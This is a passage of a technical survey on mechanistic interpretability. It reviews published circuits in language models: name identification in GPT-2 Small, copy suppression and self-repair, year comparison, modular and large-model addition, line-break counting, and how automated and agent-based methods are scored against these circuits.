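should be small, where "\ K" means "with K also knocked out". If K is the name movers, the naive circuit loses its output heads while the full model still has backups, so the score is large. There are far too many sets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that they built up one node at a time to make the score as large as possible. Their circuit did well on the random sets and the classes, and the naive circuit did not. But the deliberate search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, and on this test the two circuits did about equally badly.

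A score of 3.09 is most of the 3.56 gap between the working model and one with no preference. GPT-2 Small therefore contains interactions that the 26 heads don't capture. The high-scoring sets mixed heads from several classes (one consisted of 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2), and the researchers could not identify what was missing.

Minimality requires every node v in the circuit to matter. For each v there must be some set K of other nodes such that knocking out v as well as K changes the score:

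|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

Once the other three S-inhibition heads are removed, removing head 8.10 cuts the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. At the other extreme, removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9 lowers it from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after all the name movers and negative heads are removed. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference.

That test is lenient because the analyst may choose K to suit each head, and a change in either direction counts. Name mover 9.6 passed because removing it after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. The published minimality results imply a score of 2.62 for the undamaged circuit, about half a logit below what the faithfulness result implies, so small differences between heads deserve little weight.

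Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% in a control that repeated "John" instead. This matched the prediction, but the circuit doesn't explain why the model still chose correctly in most cases. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) finds that in these sentences several S-inhibition heads still attend mostly to the second "John".

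### Heads that lower the right answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Removing both raises the circuit's logit difference to 4.07. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account of head 10.7 by studying it on ordinary web text. In this account, earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text, and 10.7 then attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour "love", and 10.7 suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war". In the name task the copied prediction is correct, so suppressing it makes the model perform worse.

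Much of the evidence comes from the weights. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token made it one of the ten that the head suppressed most. To test what the head attends to, the researchers gave it a query representing the prediction of one token and keys representing each token's presence in the text. The strongest match was the predicted token in 95.72% of cases. Matches were much weaker in a control where the query also represented a token's presence, which suggests that matching between identical tokens does not explain the result.

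McDougall and colleagues then measured how much of the head's effect on ordinary text the account covers. They deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. From each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit, and only if the token was among the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly. They compared the model's predictions before and after using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

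effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only where it reads gave 95.2%, so most of the unexplained part lies in what it writes. This account of a single head is unusually thorough because it covers ordinary text, not just one task. It doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act, and it is still unclear why training produces such heads. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turns the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This fits the hedging explanation, but McDougall and colleagues note that it could be a side effect of correcting naive copying.

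### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads changed their outputs and made up for most of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

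Copy suppression accounts for some of this. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. A name mover's output makes the negative heads attend more to the name it copied and the backup heads attend less to it. Once the name movers are gone, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it. Removing the "Mary" direction from the name movers' output made little difference to most backup heads, so they respond to some other part of that output, which nobody has identified.

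The backup class is loosely defined. Wang and colleagues chose its eight heads by setting an arbitrary threshold on their effect after the knockout. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two favour "John" in different ways. Rushing and Nanda found that backup heads also move names on ordinary text when the model is intact, so "backup" describes their role in this task rather than a fixed function.

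*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise measurements. On the paper's sentences, removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their earlier outputs reduced the logit difference by a further 0.57, which shows that the change in the backups supports the answer.

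They also tested whether researchers could have found the backups without knowing about them. Their method measures the effect of ablating each head, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.941 at picking out the eight known backups. The best standard attribution method they tried on the intact model scored 0.665. Gong and colleagues prove that no measurement of a part alone on the intact model can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

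Adding the top eight heads from this ranking to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness, measured with the name movers removed, from 0.47 to 0.24. A cruder method, which chose heads with large effects after the removal, reduced it to 0.18. But knocking out the heads chosen by the cruder method resembled knocking out the known backups much less, so a circuit can score better on completeness even when it contains the wrong heads.

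"Dormant" suggests a part that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They varied the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) to its value with the two names exchanged (λ = −1), and measured the contribution E of each later head. For seven of the ten heads they tested, a straight line fitted well:

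E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ was negative for all seven heads, so they contribute less the more strongly the name movers favour the right name. The relation holds throughout the range, including in the intact model, and an ablation only moves the model along the line. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. This result gives copy suppression a larger role than the 39% figure does, though the two studies measure contributions differently.

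The straight lines are good evidence against a single threshold at which backup heads take over. They are weaker evidence against thresholds in individual sentences, because the fits use averages over 300 sentence pairs, and thresholds at different points could average out to a smooth curve. Two of the backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response.

Self-repair also occurs outside this task. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. After they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit on factual questions. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text across several model families, but it was partial and varied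 greatly from token to token.

Some of this compensation is a by-product of layer normalisation. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up what remains. By Rushing and Nanda's own rough estimate, this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. Normalisation explains less in the name task. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the backup heads still kept about 80% of their growth.

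Self-repair can cause ablation to miss an important component, just as an OR gate can. Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can often work despite this, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and repair is seldom complete. For the name movers, however, repair is nearly complete.

### What a description of the circuit has to express

A description of this circuit has to include pointers, because an account in which heads only copy tokens would leave out the position signal, which is stronger than the token signal. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, showed how independent the pointer is of the names. They split the weight matrices of each S-inhibition head into components that each write along a single direction, and found that one or two components per head account for most of its connection to name mover 9.9. They then replaced the output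 of 8.10 with a vector along one such direction, which came from the weights and so contained no information about the names in the sentence. Depending on how they scaled it, the name mover avoided either the first or the second name, whichever names these were.

The circuit has two forms of inhibition. S-inhibition heads reduce another head's attention to a token position, and have little effect on the output without name movers. Negative name movers lower a token's logit directly. Removing the name movers should therefore affect the two forms differently. A minus sign on an edge would not capture this difference, so the description also has to record what the edge acts on.

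Redundancy is harder to represent in a graph. The naive circuit closely matches the intact model but is wrong about what happens after damage. Adding the backup heads as nodes helps, but their contribution depends on what the name movers write, so the description must include that dependence to predict the effects of damage. Whether it needs to do so depends partly on what the abstraction is meant to preserve. If it is only meant to reproduce the model's normal behavior on this task, the 13 heads are enough.

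Four S-inhibition heads jointly carry two variables, the repeated name and its position, and each head's output contains both. Treating each head as a node therefore neither separates the variables nor represents either one as a whole. Directions in the residual stream may do this better. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) identifies a direction for position and finds that, at the last token, only the S-inhibition heads write a value to it that changes with the order of the names. Wang and colleagues changed the two signals by changing the source sentence, which doesn't show where each signal lies in the heads' outputs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, looks for parts of those outputs that an experimenter can swap to change the position without changing the name.

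## Circuits that compare, add and count

The circuits for induction and for choosing a name consist mostly of attention heads that copy tokens or influence one another. Tasks with numbers usually also require computation, because the answer is seldom a token the model can copy from the text. Heads can fetch a number, but another part of the model has to compute with it. In the circuits below, MLP neurons do much of this computation, or the model arranges numbers along a circle or curve so that a simple operation gives the answer.

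### Later years in GPT-2 Small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 Small on 10,000 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Because many answers are correct, they added up the probabilities of all years after the start year and subtracted the probabilities of the remaining years. The model scored 81.7% on average, out of a possible 100%.

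The year-comparison circuit was found by path patching, as in the name circuit, with a corrupted sentence in which the start year ends in 01. With this input, a component that normally favours years after 32 favours years after 01, which makes many wrong answers more likely. Tracing back from the logits showed that MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects. The MLPs get the start year from attention heads, and six more heads, in layers 5 to 8, supply it to MLP 8. The heads attend from the final "17" to "32", and their output raises the logit of "32" above that of any other token.

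Two of the six, 5.5 and 6.9, are also the clearer induction heads in the name circuit. This makes sense, because "32" followed the earlier "17". But here "32" is a wrong answer, and the MLPs have to turn it into a preference for later years. Hanna and colleagues separated each MLP's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later MLPs:

| MLP | Drop in score from corrupting the direct route | Drop from corrupting the route through later MLPs | Years that its output raises |
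|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | no general preference for later years |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | years after the start year |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | years after the start year |
| 11 | only route | none | roughly the first 50 years after the start year |

No single neuron can compute "greater than", because the set of correct answers changes with the start year, while a neuron always writes along the same direction and its activation changes only how much it writes. But many neurons with different directions can add up to the right output. Summing the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 gives a rough version of the comparison. These neurons are hard to interpret individually, so the circuit is a natural test for transcoders, which are sparse, more interpretable substitutes for MLPs.

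To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed the corrupted sentence to everything except the circuit's own paths. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they corrupted only the circuit, the score fell to −36.6%, which means the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones.

Researchers know less about how the MLPs use the start year they receive. At the input to these MLPs, the start years lie in order along a curve, which looks like a good basis for a comparison, but experiments don't show that the model depends on this order. Ablating the dimensions that contain the curve had little effect. Removing all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs only lowered the score to 64.7%.

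The circuit also operates on prompts other than the original, including some where its output is wrong. It accounts for nearly all of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17". Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model should predict an earlier year, but the same circuit becomes active and the model predicts a later one. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", the model repeats "32". The program line `end > start` would therefore describe the circuit's output on the original task but misdescribe when the circuit operates. Hanna and colleagues could not rule out that the MLPs hold a memorised table of which years follow which, and they place the mechanism between memorisation and general arithmetic.

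### Modular addition as rotation

The evidence for a circular layout is much stronger in a network trained only to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

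For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus. The network computes its answer in three steps:

1. The embedding represents a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b likewise.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into the point for the sum, using

   cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

   sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

3. The output matrices give each candidate answer c the score

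   cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos w(a+b−c)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a full turn, so the score is highest when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of P.

With a modulus of 7 and a frequency of 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees. Take a = 3 and b = 5, whose sum is 8, or 1 modulo 7. The embedding gives (−0.901, 0.434) for 3 and (−0.223, −0.975) for 5. The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62, and the second gives 0.78. The point (0.62, 0.78) is where the number 1 lies on the circle. The scores are then:

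| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

One frequency is enough for a modulus of 7, but with a modulus of 113 the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores. The right answer scores highest at every frequency, while the wrong answers that score well differ from one frequency to the next. If the five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

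Nanda and colleagues checked this account by examining the weights and by ablation. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits, over every pair of inputs and every candidate answer. The matrix from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When they removed those ten directions from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than chance. They also ran a test that few circuits have passed, removing every component of the logits outside the five frequencies. The loss fell by 70%, so the part the account leaves out was mostly noise.

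The network fits its training pairs early but starts to answer new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as grokking. Because they knew which five frequencies the circuit used, Nanda and colleagues could measure how well the network did with only those frequencies and how well it did without them. These measurements showed that the circuit formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, before performance on new pairs improved, which accuracy alone had not revealed.

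The second step, which multiplies a function of a by a function of b, is the least certain. A transformer has no component designed specifically to multiply two inputs, but attention can do it because a head multiplies a value by an attention weight, and both can depend on the inputs. Most of the neurons (433 of 512) behave like products of sines and cosines at a single frequency, but this describes the result of the multiplication better than how the network computes it.

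### A second algorithm for the same task

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the rotation method the clock algorithm and reports that a network without the means to multiply learns a different algorithm. The researchers trained an ordinary one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, and another whose attention weights they fixed to a constant, so that its attention layer could only add the two embeddings.

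Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The second network works with the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which slice of the disc contains the midpoint, hence the "pizza". The midpoint's angle is half the one the network needs, apart from a possible half turn. To double it, the network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, and absolute values are easy to build from neurons that set negative numbers to zero. The score for candidate c becomes

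|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The second factor is the clock score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. In the modulo-7 example, these four pairs all have the sum 1:

| Pair | Clock score for 1 | Pizza score for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

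The algorithm fails completely for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The trained network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. It answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three.

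When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the second network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The clock formula describes the wrong mechanism, yet its score falls within the 60–80% that Barez and colleagues consider typical of a published circuit. The dependence on a − b shows which mechanism is present, and a researcher who looked only at the circular embeddings, or only at accuracy, would miss it.

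Small changes in design determine which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues varied how far attention could depart from a constant and found that networks switched sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention was allowed to vary more. Wider networks switched only when attention could vary further. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings by the researchers' strict criterion, and among networks with two to four layers the share was 6–12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

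*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one more abstract algorithm that covers these variants. Whether clock and pizza count as one mechanism or two depends on what the description is supposed to predict. "Place the numbers on circles and raise the score of the answer whose angle matches the sum" describes both, but it doesn't predict that the pizza network won't clearly favor one answer for 2 and 6, or what will happen when an experimenter changes only the distance between two inputs.

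### Addition in large models

The last digit of a sum follows addition modulo 10, even though ordinary addition isn't modular. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters represent a number by its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a direction in which numbers increase. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix. The circle of period 2 separates odd from even, the one of period 10 gives the last digit, and the one of period 100 gives the rough size.

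To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers corrupted the first number in prompts such as "a + b =" and then patched in either the true activation or an approximation of it. The true activation raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. A nine-term helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions of greatest variance and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. The helix therefore captures most of the information the models use for addition. It did worse than the directions of greatest variance on integer division and multiplication by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

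Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, which they studied most closely, a few heads move the two numbers to the final position, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. But the researchers could not isolate the multiplication that turns two helices into a third, and Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in the small network either. The evidence is therefore stronger for circular representations of the inputs and the sum than for the clock algorithm in particular.

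Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) studied two of the same models and two versions of Llama 3, and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) in the middle and late MLPs are enough for correct arithmetic. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One in Llama3-8B, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. The researchers call the collection of many such rules, each adding a little to the right answer, a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. This test was less strict than it sounds, because they had drawn up the types by looking at activation patterns and counted an overlap of 60% as a match.

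The two accounts partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active whenever both numbers are odd follows a simple rule, and it is also periodic with period 2. The accounts differ over whether the rules are unrelated or work together to build one position on a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, though only for Llama-3.1-8B. It identifies 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. Zero-ablating them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas ablating all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the right answer on that circle.

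This suggests that the model uses simple rules to implement a periodic representation. Ablating only the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity, as the periodic account predicts. Some of the neurons may also help explain the missing multiplication. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two numbers. On the calendar and clock questions described below, one of these numbers depends on the first input and the other on the second in about 17 of the 28 neurons. In plain addition, both numbers depend on both inputs.

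The calendar questions also show that a model can represent values on a circle without using that circle to compute its answer. When asked "what month is six months after August?", Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around its circle of months. When Feucht and colleagues patched the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Patching from a question about August into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. It also raised the probability of 114, which has the same position as 14 on every circle whose period divides 100. The circle of months appears at the word "August", but at the final position the researchers could not reliably detect it until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

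Feucht and colleagues could steer the model's answers by moving its activations around the circles, but only after making the circles ten times their normal size. This limits the causal evidence, because other information probably contributes to the answers as well. They also did not explain how the model converts 14 to February.

Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence for any of this. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. They then trained networks of different designs on the same data and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, a type of recurrent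 network, scored at chance, although its peak at period 10 was larger. The LSTM's average embeddings for the ten last digits differed, but the differences were small compared with the spread among numbers sharing a last digit. Fu and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues among the studies that inferred modular structure from such peaks, but the criticism applies less to that work, which also removed the periodic components and measured the effect on performance.

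Other findings don't fully fit either account. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes work by Baeumel and colleagues in which models computed units, tens and hundreds in separate circuits, even when a three-digit number was a single token. It also describes work by Štefánik and colleagues in which models were more accurate at arithmetic the closer their representations of the answers were to a set of sine waves. Large models probably combine several methods, and the mix may vary with the model and the operation.

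### Counting characters to break a line

A curved representation also appears when a model predicts line breaks, which isn't an explicitly arithmetic task. Some documents, such as old emails and source code, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a break, a model must estimate how many characters the current line contains, compare that with the usual width and check whether the next word fits. None of these quantities appears in the input, because the model receives tokens of varying length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, the width is 50, the line already contains 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum" with its space and full stop, needs ten, so the model predicts a line break.

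They first looked at features from a learned dictionary and found ten that track the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlap, so two features are usually active at once. They then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A straight-line fit also predicts the count very well (R² = 0.985), so a researcher who ran only that fit would have concluded that the model stores the count along one direction.

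A curve through six dimensions keeps the vectors for 150 counts similar in length and neighbouring counts distinct. If the counts lay along one direction, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest would need very long vectors. Giving each count its own dimension would use up much of the residual stream.

The curve also allows a comparison that a line does not. If count and width were single numbers, an attention head could only multiply them to get its score, and the result would keep growing with no peak at the edge of the line. On a circle, the head can use a rotation instead. Suppose each character corresponds to an angle θ, the line contains i characters and the width is k. If the head's QK matrix rotates the count forward by ε characters, the score is proportional to

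cos θ(k − i − ε)

which peaks when exactly ε characters remain. This is the same trick that modular addition uses to score candidate answers. The model's real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do essentially this. They call them boundary heads. Each attends to the previous line break, where the model stores the line's width, when the current count is slightly below that width.

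One such head isn't precise enough, since the first boundary head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and together the heads' outputs separate all the relevant distances. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, that boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

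Many heads produce the count together. In the first layer, each head roughly estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Ablating one head would therefore show that the head matters but would not reveal the curve.

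Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's prediction by replacing the count within the six dimensions alone. They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary text, it drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only moderate effects. They did not determine how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles next words that span several tokens.

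### Describing circles and curves

Circles fit poorly with the many descriptions of networks that treat features as independent directions, each active to some degree. In the modulo-7 example, the cosine is 0.62 for both 1 and 6, and only the sine distinguishes them, so neither coordinate has a definite meaning without the other. Treating features as independent also allows combinations that no line of text would produce, such as the feature for 35–55 characters being active together with one for a much higher range. If someone switched on both, the model's behaviour would reveal little about how it counts.

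The ten count features together reproduce the curve quite well, so they describe the count accurately. They are less suited to describing what the boundary heads do. Pairing them with the ten width features gives 100 weights, and a list of them doesn't show that one rotation produces them all. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax". They also say that they could hardly have found the curve without the features. Their first attempt, which used only probes and patching, went badly because they didn't yet know which quantities the model tracked.

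It is unclear how many quantities have such curves. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for curves representing bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in Gemma-2 and Qwen3 models. They found one-dimensional curves for quantities the model could read from individual tokens. Quantities that required combining information across positions, or extracting meaning, had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports features in open models that are active over ranges of line position, and says that automatically generated labels for these features often omit their role in counting.

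Researchers can see a circle only if they put the inputs in the right order. For years modular multiplication seemed to lack the tidy structure of modular addition, because networks trained on it appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this appearance came from arranging the numbers in their usual order. When the numbers are arranged as successive powers of a suitable number, multiplication becomes addition of the exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their places in this list, 2 and 3, to get 5. The fifth number is 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. In this order the network's embedding uses only a few frequencies, and its neurons fall into groups by frequency. A researcher whose vocabulary included circles would still have missed the mechanism by assuming the usual order of the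 numbers.

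## How well established the published circuits are

Researchers now use several of these circuits as references, judging a new method or abstraction by whether it reproduces the published account. This test is reliable only if the account is accurate, so other researchers have rechecked the circuits. They have mostly confirmed that the published parts matter, but have found less support for the exact lists of parts and connections and for their labels.

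### Scoring a search algorithm against circuits found by hand

Finding a circuit by hand takes a long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated that stage with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the task, the clean and corrupted inputs, and the units. ACDC then starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted input, and deletes the edge for good if

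D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

Here G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph so far, D is the KL divergence between their predictions, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets.

On the year-comparison task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges included every type of component in their circuit. This agreement is very unlikely to be chance. But ACDC is designed to copy the way researchers search by hand, so the agreement is better evidence that the automation works than that the circuit is right.

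ACDC decides on each edge only once, so the order in which it visits edges can change the circuit it finds. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer alone, and the threshold τ is 0.01. Cutting the first head's edge raises the divergence by 0.001, so ACDC deletes it. Cutting the second head's edge would now raise the divergence by 0.8, so ACDC keeps it. In the opposite order, ACDC would have kept the first head's edge and deleted the second's. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results.

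"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" scored ACDC by treating the hand-made circuit as correct and measuring, over a range of thresholds, the share of its edges that ACDC recovered and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. ACDC beat two rival methods on the name task and on year comparison, but its scores depended heavily on the corrupted inputs and on the measure of performance. On two small networks compiled from known programs, it did badly with activations from the usual corrupted inputs and perfectly when activations were set to zero instead.

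Conmy and colleagues call this kind of score imperfect. Its main weakness is that it treats the hand-made circuit as correct, so a method that reproduces the original researchers' mistakes gets a perfect score. If half the edges in the hand-made circuit are unnecessary, a method that finds exactly the necessary half is scored as recovering only 50% of the circuit.

### Scoring an AI agent against published explanations

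Explanations of what the parts do have the same weakness. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent 20 prompts and a list of the parts in each of six published circuits. Two were for the name task, in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The others were for year comparison, acronyms, the colours of objects, and tracking which object is in which box. For each part, the agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and see which tokens the part's output favoured. In each round it proposed several hypotheses and designed experiments to choose between them, making about 14 tool calls per part. Claude Opus 4.1 then grouped parts with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged the results by matching each explanation to one of the roles in the original paper.

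The agent often agreed with the human experts, though seldom completely. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and explained them in a single pass, did about as well. Designing experiments may therefore add little, though the scoring gave no credit for the agent's tests on new sentences, and Claude had already learned the answer to at least one task.

When the researchers asked Claude about the name circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed all of Wang and colleagues' previous-token, duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads by class. Its only mistake in those classes was adding heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit. Claude's prior knowledge was not obvious from its work as the agent, because it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly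 avoided the paper's terms and still got some heads wrong. For the box-tracking task, Claude could guess an algorithm much like the published one without any experiments.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the systems relied on memory by mixing shuffled results into the real experimental results for the name task. Performance barely changed until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, and then fell substantially. The systems must have used the evidence, because a system that only recited the paper would not have got worse. The stable performance up to 70% is harder to interpret, because either memory or an ability to read noisy data would produce it.

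Some of the disagreements between the agent and the published circuits came from errors in the published labels. Head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, labelled a "previous-token" head, attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The researchers checked it because the agent's experiments had not consistently shown the published pattern. Scoring the agent on whether it replicated the published label would have penalized a correct answer. In the box-tracking circuit, several heads labelled as fetching the object's name also did not do so consistently.

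Haklay and colleagues' weight-swapping measure doesn't depend on the published labels. On this measure, the agent's best grouping out of 15 attempts was more coherent than the experts' on three of five tasks (for example, 0.30 against 0.16 for acronyms), but the agent's average was below the experts' score on every task.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested the reference circuits directly. They took two synthetic circuits from compiled networks and four from trained models: induction, the name task, year comparison, and a circuit that completes variable names in the documentation of Python code. They set three demanding standards:

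- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the examples (40–60%) and lower on the rest.
- **Independence:** once the researchers knock out the circuit, what is left of the model should have scores unrelated to those of the full model.
- **Minimality:** every edge should matter more than at least 90% of irrelevant edges. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed one edge from each.

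| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Name task | fail | fail | fail |
| Year comparison | fail | fail | fail |

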